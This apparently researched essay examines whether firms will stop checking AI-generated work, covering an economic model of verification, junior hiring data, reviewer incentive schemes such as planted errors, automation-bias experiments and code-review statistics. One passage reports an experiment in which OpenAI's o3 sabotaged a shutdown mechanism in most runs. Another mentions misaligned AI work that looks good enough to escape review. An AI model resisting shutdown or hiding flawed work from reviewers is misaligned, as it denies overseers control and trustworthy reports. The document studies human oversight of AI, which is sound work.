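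The footnote probably understates free-riding on shared tools. It assumes a vast number of tiny firms, each of which would have almost no reason to contribute because its effort would not noticeably improve the tools. For ordinary review, the footnote overstates the problem, because a firm that checks its invoices catches its own errors whatever other firms do. Free-riding is therefore a better explanation for a shortage of common tests and incident records than for a firm's decision to stop reading its AI's work.

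### How much would a firm choose to spend?

The example held the verification budget B at 0.3. In an extension, Catalini and colleagues let the firm choose B to keep the following total as low as possible:

C(B) + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − s_v(B)) × L_a

C(B) is what the firm spends on checking. The rest is what the leak costs the firm, where ℓ is the cost per unit of leak from lawsuits, insurance or lost reputation. For example, if AI does every task, S is 2 and checking costs 10 × B², the firm checks a share of 2B of its AI's work, and its best budget is ℓ × (1 − τ) × L_a / 10.

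| Case | ℓ | τ | L_a | Best B | Share checked | Leak as a share of AI work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.7 | 10 | 0.30 | 60% | 12% |
| Liability halves | 0.5 | 0.7 | 10 | 0.15 | 30% | 21% |
| AI use grows by half | 1 | 0.7 | 15 | 0.45 | 90% | 3% |
| Alignment improves | 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.10 | 20% | 8% |

The budget rises with liability and scale, and falls as alignment improves. In the last row, the firm cuts its checking by two-thirds and the leak still shrinks, because there is less misaligned work to catch. So a fall in checking doesn't by itself show that risk has risen. But the example assumes that the firm knows how aligned its AI is. If the firm believes τ is 0.9 when it is really 0.7, it checks 20% of the work and the leak is 24%, twice the starting level.

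The growth in the third row depends on C(B) not including L_a, which lets the firm check 15 units of AI work to the same standard for the cost of checking 10. This is roughly true when an automated test suite does the checking, but not when people read the work. If checking costs rise in proportion to the volume of work, L_a cancels out of the firm's choice, and more AI work gives the firm no extra reason to check.

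Catalini and colleagues also conclude that checking falls to a minimum when firms face no liability, but they get this result by dropping the firm's revenue from the calculation. Their full profit formula includes revenue, and in it only checked AI work adds to output, so a firm has a reason to check even if nobody can sue it. If each checked unit brought in 0.3 of extra revenue, the firm in the example would choose the same budget of 0.3 with no liability. Dropping revenue makes sense if buyers can't tell checked work from unchecked work and so pay the same for both, which Catalini and colleagues argue in words. The result therefore depends on the same doubtful assumption about customers as the claim that competition makes skipping checks the dominant strategy.

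### Which assumptions do the most work?

Unchecked AI work adds nothing to output in the model, even when it is correct. In the earlier case, there are 100 units of AI labour, 60% of it checkable, and alignment is 0.9. The 60 checkable units count as production and 4 units leak. The remaining 36 are aligned but unchecked, so they don't count as output. But a correct invoice is worth the same whether or not someone has checked it. The assumption therefore makes unchecked AI look worse for the economy than it would be. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that firms profit from using unchecked AI work.

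The definition of checking matters even more. Catalini and colleagues reclassify any check that becomes measurable, such as a unit test, as execution, and count only what still needs human judgement as verification. The test suite that was so important for catching errors in Bun would not count, so it is true almost by definition that computing power can't make checking cheaper. The one exception is AI that reviews other AI, which they penalise heavily for mistakes the AIs share.

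*Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) gives a more useful formula because it includes mechanical checks. If machines can do a share m of the checking, and people have the capacity to do a share v of the rest, the checked share is m + (1 − m) × v. With m at 0.2 and v at 0.5, the checked share is 60%. If the volume of output doubles and the number of reviewers doesn't, v halves and the checked share falls to 40%. With m at 0.9, the same doubling lowers the checked share only from 95% to 92.5%. Software is closer to the second case because tests cover a lot of it.

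Catalini and colleagues also assume that alignment decays. They cite experiments in which AI systems misbehaved. In one, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers told it to allow the shutdown. These experiments show that capable systems can act against their users' wishes, but not that misbehaviour grows as the unchecked share grows. The drop from 79 to 7 came from a change in instructions. A finished model doesn't change because people stop checking it, so alignment would drift only if something else changed, such as how the next version is trained or how firms use the current one.

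The results depend heavily on the speed of the decay. With T at 0.1 and a gap of 0.4, alignment settles at 0.20 if η is 1, but at 0.71 if η is 0.1, and the leak falls from 32 units to 11. Slowing the decay this much helps more than spending five times as much human time on oversight. Nobody has estimated η or the other parameters. The model can show which way things would move under its assumptions, but it can't forecast how much AI work will go unchecked in any given year.

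The core argument also treats wages as fixed, which may be its weakest point. If AI replaces many skilled workers, some will look for work as reviewers, and reviewers' pay may fall. In the example with K_C = 2, halving the wage leaves every task automated but cuts the highest cost of a check to 0.25, below the budget of 0.3, so no work goes unchecked. Catalini and colleagues instead expect the best reviewers' pay to rise as such reviewers become scarce. In one extension, pay rises faster than skill, so a more experienced reviewer costs more per check. The market for top experts may well work this way, but taken literally, this assumption reverses the core model, because a loss of experience would then make checking cheaper.

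The model simplifies checking in two ways. First, it counts the whole feedback delay as a cost of checking, because the reviewer is responsible for the outcome until the truth comes out. But an engineer can find most flaws in a bridge design in days, even though a flaw might take decades to bring the bridge down. Second, B is the same for every task in the core model, so a firm would spend no more on checking a drug dose than on checking a marketing email. The extension on scarce experts is more realistic. It predicts that firms will keep paying for expert review in fields such as healthcare and finance, where mistakes cost them a lot, and drop it where harm is spread thinly.

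Some of the extensions don't support the conclusions drawn from them. One models rivalry between countries by giving each a score equal to its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. The stated conclusion is that rivalry drives both countries to neglect alignment. But a country can't change its rival's capability in this model, so the size of the multiple doesn't affect what it should do. The countries neglect alignment because it doesn't add to their scores, though rivalry may well contribute in reality.

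### What have critics said?

There has been little published criticism, and most of it is informal. The best-known critic, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, summarised the argument with some sympathy in *Import AI 447* (Clark, 2026), then asked whether the paper was "theory slop". Parts of it read to him like AI-generated text, and he thought the economic theory was there more for show than to support the argument. He added that there was no real way to know. The problems with the revenue term and the rivalry equation suggest that he was right about some of the formal sections, but they don't affect the simpler point that people's capacity to check may grow more slowly than the amount of AI work.

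Another objection is that the idea is contradictory, since an AI that matches the best human experts shouldn't need people to check it. The blogger thinkingaides makes this argument in a *Theory Slop* post drafted with AI help, as does a reader commenting on Import AI. The objection is stronger against checking for ordinary mistakes than against checking for misalignment. In the model, capability and alignment are separate quantities, and if alignment is perfect, the leak is zero however little people check. The model's conclusion therefore depends on AI systems being both highly capable and misaligned to some degree, which the equations assume without explaining why.

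thinkingaides also points out that doctors, lawyers and engineers can lose their licences over work they sign without checking, so that skipping the check is hardly rational for them. Catalini and colleagues can accept this, since it amounts to a high value of ℓ. It does narrow the claim, which then applies mainly to work that nobody has to sign. A further complaint in the same post is that the paper fails to cite Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, in which one bad component ruins a whole product. As scholarship that may be fair, but the model doesn't work that way. An unchecked task in it wastes its own output and leaves the checked tasks productive.

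When Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives* asked whether the theory was too closely based on software, Catalini replied that the effect just appears there first, because software has the fastest feedback and the most automated tests. Those features also make software one of the easiest fields to check, so under the model, the more dangerous cases should be in slow fields such as corporate strategy, where a plan can look good for years before it fails.

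### Are firms hiring fewer juniors?

Catalini and colleagues cite a relative fall in young workers' employment in AI-exposed occupations as direct evidence of the Missing Junior Loop. The evidence that junior employment has fallen in the United States is fairly good, but the evidence that AI caused the fall is weaker.

The most prominent study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. It found no widespread job loss across the economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. An earlier version of the study put the shortfall at 16%. In that version, the losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate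 work rather than to assist with it, as one would expect from the theory.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts descriptive, not causal. The pattern weakens when they account for education, and it is stronger in their payroll data than in national surveys. Some of the divergence also began before generative AI.

Gan summarises two other studies that offer conflicting evidence. Hosseini and Lichtinger used the employment records of about 65 million American workers to compare firms that had advertised for people to integrate generative AI with firms that hadn't. Junior employment at the adopting firms fell by about 9% relative to the others within six quarters of early 2023. The fall came from slower hiring rather than departures, and the trend in senior employment didn't change. This is close to the pattern that the Missing Junior Loop requires. But Lambert and Schindler found that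 jobs exposed to AI are often jobs that people can do from home. When they accounted for remote work, the apparent effect of AI on hiring shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from zero.

The timing also casts doubt on AI as the cause, since *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) dates the start of the decline to before ChatGPT's release. Gan scored more than 19,000 task descriptions by whether they involve producing work or judging it, and similarly found that office occupations heavy in production had grown more slowly in every period since 2012, with no break after 2022. A test for a specific effect on young workers found none, but it used data that can't detect changes in hiring, where Hosseini and Lichtinger found their effect. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes another explanation, that general hiring slowdowns hit new entrants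 hardest whatever the cause.

Evidence from other countries is mixed too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a national study from Denmark that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment, and a British study that found firms with high exposure to AI slowed their hiring, especially of juniors. AI has probably reduced junior hiring in some exposed occupations, but these studies don't yet show how much of the decline is due to AI and how much to remote work and a weak job market.

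Even a clear effect on junior hiring would not show that reviewers are running out. Gan distinguishes the immediate strain on reviewers, when output grows faster than they can read it, from a later shortage of reviewers because fewer people were trained. Gan has some evidence of the first from ICLR, a large AI research conference. The number of reviews there has kept pace with submissions since 2021, at about four per paper, but reviews have become shorter since 2022 and reviewers report less confidence in them. Gan describes the predicted shortage as untested.

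Whether the loss of junior training reduces the number of senior reviewers will stay untested for some time, because today's missing juniors would have taken years to become senior reviewers. Suppose that the 19% shortfall in juniors began in 2023 and is permanent, and that it takes ten years to become a senior reviewer. Suppose also that 3.3% of senior reviewers leave each year, which is the exit rate in one of Gan's illustrations if its periods are years. The number of senior reviewers in exposed occupations would then not start to fall until 2033, and by the early 2050s it would be about a tenth lower than otherwise. Farsight quotes Catalini and his co-authors as expecting AI to transform the global economy within 12 to 24 months. If they are right, the loss of junior training comes much too late to explain why checking would shrink, and growth in the volume of AI work would have to account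 for nearly all of the decline.

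## Can people be kept attentive when AI is rarely wrong?

Even a firm with enough reviewers can get very little review. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reading AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. A hospital's records would still show that a doctor had approved every message. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) fears that policymakers who rely on human review of government AI will "confuse human presence with human judgment".

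The break-even rule treats the share of errors a checker catches as fixed. In practice, that share depends on how carefully the checker reads, which a firm usually can't observe because an approval looks the same whether the checker read the output closely or glanced at it.

### Why paying for accuracy stops working

Suppose a firm pays a reviewer for each output that turns out to be right. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 outputs, a reviewer who approves everything unread still earns 99.9% of the maximum. As AI errors get rarer, it costs more to motivate anyone to look for them, which Bastani and Cachon call the human-AI contracting paradox. Knowledge at Wharton lists three ways a firm might rationally respond, even when a person and an AI together would do the job best. It could delay adopting the AI, choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert, or rely on the AI alone and accept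 occasional failures. Only the third response fits the prediction that firms will stop checking, and a firm could choose it without any pressure from rivals.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. In their model, a reviewer chooses an effort level *e* between 0 and 1, which the firm can't see. Effort costs the reviewer c(*e*) and catches an AI error with probability q(*e*). In their simplest case, q(*e*) = *e* and c(*e*) = *e*²/2, so an effort of 0.5 catches half the errors and, if we count in dollars, costs the reviewer 12.5 cents. If the AI's error rate is *p* and the firm pays *R* for each correct output, the reviewer's expected gain is:

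*R* × (1 − *p* + *p* × *e*) − *e*²/2

A little more effort raises expected pay at the rate *R* × *p* and the cost of effort at the rate *e*. The reviewer therefore chooses *e* = *R* × *p*, so a firm that wants an effort of 0.5 has to set *R* at 0.5/*p*.

| AI's error rate | Pay per correct output | Errors caught per 1,000 outputs | Pay per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | 50 | $95 |
| 1% | $50 | 5 | $9,950 |
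| 0.1% | $500 | 0.5 | about $1 million |

When the AI's error rate is 0.1%, the firm pays the reviewer almost $500 per output for effort that costs the reviewer 12.5 cents, and nearly all of that money rewards the reviewer for the AI being right.

Yin and colleagues show that this happens under any linear scheme, which pays a fixed amount for each correct output. To sustain a given level of effort, expected pay must be at least *C*/*p*, where *C* is a constant that depends on the effort. Random spot checks don't reduce this minimum, because a firm that checks only 5% of outputs and pays only for those has to make each payment 20 times as large.

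They then consider every scheme that bases pay only on accuracy, including bonuses for a high overall score and pay for agreeing with other reviewers. Expected pay still grows without limit as *p* falls. For a reviewer who cares only about average pay, it grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/*p*. This minimum is much lower than *C*/*p*. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/*p* grows a hundredfold but its logarithm only triples.

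The floor applies to a fixed number of tasks, and a firm can get around it by finding out whether enough outputs were correct. At an error rate of 0.1%, 100,000 outputs contain about 100 errors. A reviewer who makes an effort of 0.5 misses about 50 of them, and one who approves everything misses all 100. That difference is too large to be luck, so the firm could pay a modest bonus for missing few errors. But it would need to know which outputs were wrong, which means having someone else check all 100,000 or waiting for the failures to surface.

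Both theorems also assume that pay can't fall below zero. If it could, the firm could keep reviewers attentive cheaply. At an error rate of 0.1%, it could pay 37.5 cents per output and fine the reviewer $500 for each error that got through. The reviewer would again choose an effort of 0.5, and average pay after fines would be 12.5 cents, exactly the cost of the effort. Few employees would accept a $500 fine on a 37.5-cent task. But a doctor or engineer who could lose a licence over one missed error faces a similar penalty, so the paradox should be weaker for them.

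AI can make it more expensive for a firm to get careful work from its employees, even when none of them has the title of reviewer. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, assume that AI makes both careful and careless work easier, but helps careless work more. Suppose a good output is worth 60 to a firm, careful work always produces one, and careless work does so 80% of the time. If careful work costs the employee 3 and careless work costs 1, the firm has to pay 10 per good output to make care worthwhile for the employee, and it earns 50. If AI cuts the two costs to 2.8 and 0.2, the required pay rises to 13 and the firm's profit from careful work falls to 47. The firm then does better by paying a flat 0.2 and accepting careless work, which earns it 47.8, less than the 50 it earned before AI. Fahn and colleagues find that this can happen when employees are free to adopt AI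 without the firm's agreement.

### What reviewers do in experiments

The experiment closest to the paradox is Dell'Acqua's field study of recruiters, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professionals to assess 44 résumés, gave some of them an AI's recommendations, and varied the AI's quality at random. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the résumés and judged them less accurately than recruiters with the worse one. In this case, a firm could have got more accurate assessments by choosing a less reliable AI to keep its recruiters alert.

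People may also defer to a machine when it isn't in their interest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes one way to measure it, which is to count how often people give up a correct judgment after seeing a wrong output.

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers rigged to give the tempting answer about half the time. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those who consulted it accepted its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while people with one solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People with a chatbot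 were also more confident in their answers than those without.

Experts also defer to AI, and checking its sources may not protect them from its mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), AI help raised the accuracy of 46 doctors from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors rated whether the sources the AI cited supported its answer. They resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when no source seemed to support it, but only 35% of the time when one did. The comparison wasn't randomised, so the wrong answers that seemed to have support may also have been harder to spot.

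People tend to miss rare things even when they are looking for them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students, working without AI, sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When one cell in ten was cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. Adding reviewers and taking a majority vote made this slightly worse, because a majority vote helps only if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and these students were more likely to be wrong about the cancerous cells.

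In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than a good current system would be. Shaw and Nave's participants had much more reason to be suspicious than someone whose AI errs once in 1,000 outputs. But they were solving puzzles for small sums, with no professional reputation at risk. The experiments show that people often accept wrong outputs, but not how many errors a professional would miss when errors are very rare.

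### Does paying reviewers help?

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, a large improvement, but they still accepted most of the wrong answers. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. This matters because a firm can always offer money but can give immediate feedback only if it already knows the right answer.

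Paying people may help less when they get no feedback. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment with a chatbot that was usually wrong. Payment raised chatbot users' accuracy from 9% to 16%, while people with no chatbot reached 27%.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) found no consistent benefit from offering people a bonus for accuracy. The researchers asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures against tables from company reports. They presented the figures as an AI's work and made four of the last seven wrong. Half the participants could win £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate tenth, a reward that may have been too small or too unlikely to change much. Requiring participants to enter the correct figure whenever they reported an error had a clearer effect. They reported fewer real errors but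 also raised fewer false alarms, so overall accuracy didn't suffer. Many firms similarly discourage reviewers from reporting errors, by letting them approve output with one click but requiring a written explanation to reject it.

Bonuses can also encourage people to look busy. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) starts from the rule that a rational person accepts the AI's answer unless the extra pay they expect from their own greater accuracy outweighs the effort of solving the task. If a right answer pays 6p more than a wrong one and the person values that effort at 1p, their accuracy must exceed the AI's by about 17 percentage points. The researchers gave 180 people five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images, with an AI's suggestion for each, and compared three ways of paying them.

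| Pay for a correct answer | Accepted the AI's answer without trying | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on images where people usually beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6p | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| 3p, plus 3p for solving it themselves | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| 3p, plus 6p for solving it themselves when the AI is unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

The flat bonus nearly eliminated visible reliance on the AI but made accuracy slightly worse. People often chose to solve an image themselves and then gave the AI's answer anyway (45%, compared with 17% without a bonus). Some of that was honest agreement, but participants also wrote that they did it for the money. The targeted bonus worked better because it directed effort to the images where people could contribute, but it was also more tiring, and people who received it finished fewer images. A firm that judged its reviewers by how often they declined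 to accept the AI's answer would have preferred the flat bonus.

### Planting errors for reviewers to find

Yin and colleagues propose keeping reviewers attentive by making errors common enough to be worth looking for. The firm replaces the AI's output with one it knows to be wrong on a small random share of tasks, ρ, and pays a bonus *b* to a reviewer who corrects it. The bonus has to depend on giving the right answer, since a reviewer could otherwise collect it by rejecting everything. Reviewers know the share and the bonus but not which tasks contain planted errors.

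In the simple case, a reviewer who cares only about average pay settles at effort *e* = ρ × *b*, where ρ is the share of tasks with planted errors and *b* is the bonus for correcting one. Effort therefore doesn't depend on the AI's error rate. If the firm plants errors in 5% of tasks and pays $10 for each one corrected, effort is 0.5 whether the AI is wrong 10% of the time or 0.1% of the time. The reviewer corrects half the planted errors, so the average bonus is 0.05 × $10 × 0.5, or 25 cents per task. The firm also has to cover basic pay and the cost of preparing the errors. Planting errors in 1% of tasks and paying $50 would give the same effort for the same average bonus.

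Yin and colleagues applied a version of the scheme to data from an opinion survey and a protein study. It cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% for the survey and 70% for the protein study. But the reviewers were simulated and followed the model's own formula for effort, so the savings are not evidence about how people would respond.

Some evidence from people suggests that a similar change helps, though for a different reason. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app where people label medical images for prizes. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images that needed labels. The app also mixes in images with known answers and tells users whether they labeled those correctly. When the researchers increased the share of cancerous cells among the known images from 20% to 50%, users missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the rest but also raised more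 false alarms. Seeing more positive cases made them more willing to report one.

Planted errors may also keep reviewers in practice. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models a reader of medical scans whose skill grows when they diagnose an AI failure and fades when they let the AI decide. If the two effects are equally strong, the reader has to work through 91% of cases independently to stay skilled when the AI fails 10% of the time, and 99.9% when it fails 0.1% of the time. If readers learn 40% as much from checking a correct output as from diagnosing a failure, the 99.9% drops to 71%. Planting errors would also reduce the share of cases they have to work through, because it gives them more failures to diagnose.

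Planted errors need to resemble real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest altering good outputs or reusing mistakes that people have already corrected. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. A firm that tested these people only with wrong digits would have greatly overestimated how many conceptual errors they caught.

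Planted errors are less useful for training reviewers when the AI is better than they are. The AI's remaining errors are then mostly ones that people struggle to recognise, but planted errors drawn from past mistakes include only those that somebody eventually found. Reviewers might become very good at catching the planted errors without getting better at catching the rest. They might also not learn to catch misaligned behaviour that looks like good work, because nobody can plant a convincing example of a deception they haven't imagined.

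Planting errors also doesn't make checking more valuable. In the simple case, the firm pays roughly $5 in bonuses for each real error caught when the AI's error rate is 10%, $50 at 1%, $500 at 0.1% and $5,000 at 0.01%. This is far less than under pay for accuracy. But if each error costs the firm $1,000, the bonuses alone exceed the savings from checking at an error rate of 0.01%, so the firm gains by skipping the check even though it could keep its reviewers attentive.

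### Giving reviewers less to read

Firms can also show people only the outputs most likely to be wrong, so that errors are common enough to look for. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people gave an AI's predictions too little weight overall but also made less effort when the AI was confident. Under the best policy in the study, the AI decided the cases where it was confident, and people decided the uncertain ones after seeing its prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way.

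Sending people only the uncertain cases makes the paradox much less expensive for the firm. In the earlier sampling example, an AI made 5 errors in 1,000 outputs, and 4.1 of them were among the 100 outputs it was least sure of. Under pay for accuracy, an effort of 0.5 would cost about $100,000 on all 1,000 outputs but about $1,200 on the 100 uncertain ones, because there are fewer outputs to pay for and their error rate is 4.1% instead of 0.5%. Unlike planting errors, sending only uncertain cases also makes each check more valuable. But the other 0.9 errors are in outputs that the AI was confident about and nobody reads, so the firm would learn of them only through other checks or from the damage they cause.

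## Are firms checking less already?

The best evidence on whether firms are checking less comes from software, because programming teams record who approved each change and when. A programmer normally submits new code as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that someone else reviews before it joins the product. A firm that uses AI to produce many more pull requests can stop checking some of them, hand the checking to machines, have people check only a sample, or keep its human reviewers and let pull requests wait for review. Only the first of these is clearly a move towards unverified deployment.

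### Human review as a bottleneck

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The paper's November 2026 update covers 445 million work events, such as code submissions and calendar entries, from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, according to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026). The firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton compare how firms changed after adopting with how others changed over the same months. This isolates the tools' effect if early and late adopters would otherwise have changed in similar ways. Chen and Stratton think that is plausible because the timing depended partly on how long legal and security approval took at each firm.

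Woodruff gives these results for AI agents, the tools that carry out long coding tasks largely by themselves.

| Measure | Change after a firm adopted agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Reviewers' comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding (estimated) | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review (estimated) | +43.4% |
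| Issues resolved (pieces of work finished and live) | +13.7%, borderline significant |

Labour spent on review rose about as much as lines of code, so on average these firms put about as much human effort into reviewing each line as before. Reviewers also commented more on each change, which is evidence against the idea that they had begun to approve code unread. Woodruff had argued earlier the same week that most teams approve code unread, but he withdrew the claim after reading the results. Nearly four in five of the firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing.

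These results are good evidence of a bottleneck and count against the idea that firms in general have already dropped human review. They don't rule out that some firms have, since averages can hide a minority. Woodruff also suspects that firms paying to measure their engineers' work are more disciplined than most.

The effects may be growing. In their August version, with data up to March 2026, Chen and Stratton found a 30% rise in lines of code and no statistically significant rise in resolved issues. Agents may have improved since then, or firms may have learned to use them better, though the set of firms also changed. The August version also rules out a fall of more than 2.9% in the firms' overall employment. The estimate for engineers alone is less precise and doesn't rule out a fall of up to 13.8%.

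Other data show a similar gap between writing code and releasing it, but are weaker evidence about review. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Three generations of AI tools together raised the number of saved code changes by 180% but raised releases by only 30%. The paper proposes human bottlenecks as the explanation, but review is only one of these. The technology publisher O'Reilly describes data on 28 million automated workflows in which activity on unfinished code surged while activity on the main version was flat or falling. It lists product decisions, compliance and release procedures among the likely causes. A firm could have long delays in all of these and still barely read its code. Chen and Stratton's evidence is more useful here because they measured how long reviews took.

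### What a firm would gain by cutting review

A firm with a queue for review is still paying for checks, but the queue gives it a reason to cut them, because waiting adds to the cost of each check. Suppose a review takes $100 of an engineer's time, and each day that a finished change waits costs the firm $50. If the wait grows from two days to 3.1, about the increase that Chen and Stratton measured, the full cost of the check rises from $200 to about $255, even if the reviewer spends no longer on it. Under the break-even rule, the check then has to prevent over a quarter more in losses to be worth keeping.

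The effect of review speed could be much larger over several years. Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton simulated the next five years under two assumptions. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4%, to about 2.8 times the level in the slower case. The simulation quantifies Gwern's argument from Amdahl's law. But it can't be used to estimate what a firm would gain by skipping review, because that firm would also release the errors its reviewers now catch.

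Firms can also shorten the queue without dropping review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers, who rated better conditions for reviewers and more checking by authors and tools before a reviewer sees the code among the most helpful strategies. Woodruff worries that managers will instead make review look faster by letting software approve more changes automatically or by setting targets for approval times. A manager who looked only at approval times couldn't tell whether reviewers had better tools or had stopped reading the code.

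### A company that moved review to AI

At one mid-sized business-software company, human review has not kept up with the growth in AI-written code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. The company reached that goal in the tenth month. By then, it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written, and the total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

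The next table combines the shares that He and colleagues report with that growth in volume. The last two columns give approximate numbers for every 100 pull requests at the start.

| Pull requests | Share at the start | Share at the end | Number at the start | Number at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
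| Reviewed by no person | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |

People at the company looked at over twice as many pull requests as before and commented on about two-thirds more. But output grew so much faster that the number no person looked at rose about ninefold. The company's spending on human review would therefore have risen even though the share of code that people reviewed fell sharply. The share matters more for risk because it better indicates how many errors human review could miss, although AI review or tests may still catch them.

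AI seems to have taken over most of the reviewing that people at the company stopped doing. By the end, AI reviewed 84% of pull requests, including at least half of those that no person reviewed. At most 16% therefore had no review of either kind, compared with between zero and 11% at the start, so that share could have risen or fallen. These figures also don't show whether the AI reviews were good enough to replace the human ones.

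Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of the pull requests they reviewed. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, but the typical reviewer still commented on about three a month. The number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This doesn't prove that reviewers skipped reading the code, because good code may need no comment.

He and colleagues found that the company's AI-written pull requests were no less likely to get a human review than others by the same author in the same month. After the goal was announced, the AI-written ones also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging. Late in the period, however, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. It chose to drop human review for that part of the work, which is different from overworked reviewers cutting corners.

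This company had unusually strong reasons to hurry. It put no limit on its engineers' use of AI tools, and it measured success by the number of pull requests merged, which rewards quick approval. Chen and Stratton's firms also had much less extra code to review. Their pull requests rose by about a third on average after they adopted agents. Human reviewers may keep up with a third more work but not with three times as much. If so, more firms will resemble this company as their output grows, even if their attitude to checking doesn't change.

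A few teams, such as StrongDM's, rely far more heavily on machine review. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) describes a team at A Place for Mom, an American service that helps families find care for older relatives. The team built a software platform with AI agents and passes its code through ten stages of AI review. Over ten months it merged 2,822 of 3,478 pull requests. The other 19% did not reach the product, though some may have failed for reasons unrelated to review.

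### What engineers report

Surveys suggest that human review is still the norm but is often shallow. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*, reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and gains if readers conclude that people can't keep up with code review.

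In the survey, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote. But 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% work in organisations that do both. AI review is therefore common, but the 47% figure doesn't show that it has replaced human review. The survey also supports the bottleneck finding, since 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. More respondents said review had slowed since they adopted AI (38%) than said it had sped up (25%).

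In the survey, 58% of respondents said they grasp the intent of the code they review but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. These answers suggest that reviews can catch less even if a firm still requires people to review everything. The survey can't show how much of this is new, because reviewers didn't always understand every detail of human-written code either.

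Sampling requires reviewers to know where to look, but about 68% of survey respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. Only 14% said their organisations consistently apply clear standards for reviewing AI-written code. Three-quarters said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags, which helps catch false alarms but not errors the tool misses.

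CodeRabbit itself decides which changes to check based on risk. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of its low-risk changes ship without human review. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and anyone who ships risky changes without asking for a review must get human review until their record improves. This gives engineers a reason to be careful when nobody is checking them, much as inspections do in the inspection game. The incentive works only if the company finds out about defects and traces them to the right person.

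AI review may not relieve human reviewers much. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* found that developers who had adopted it reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews than those who had not. This is only a correlation, and the teams with the longest queues may have been the most eager to adopt it.

### Are more errors getting through?

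If firms had dropped checks that mattered, more errors should be reaching users. There is little sign of a sharp rise so far, but the measures of such errors are poor.

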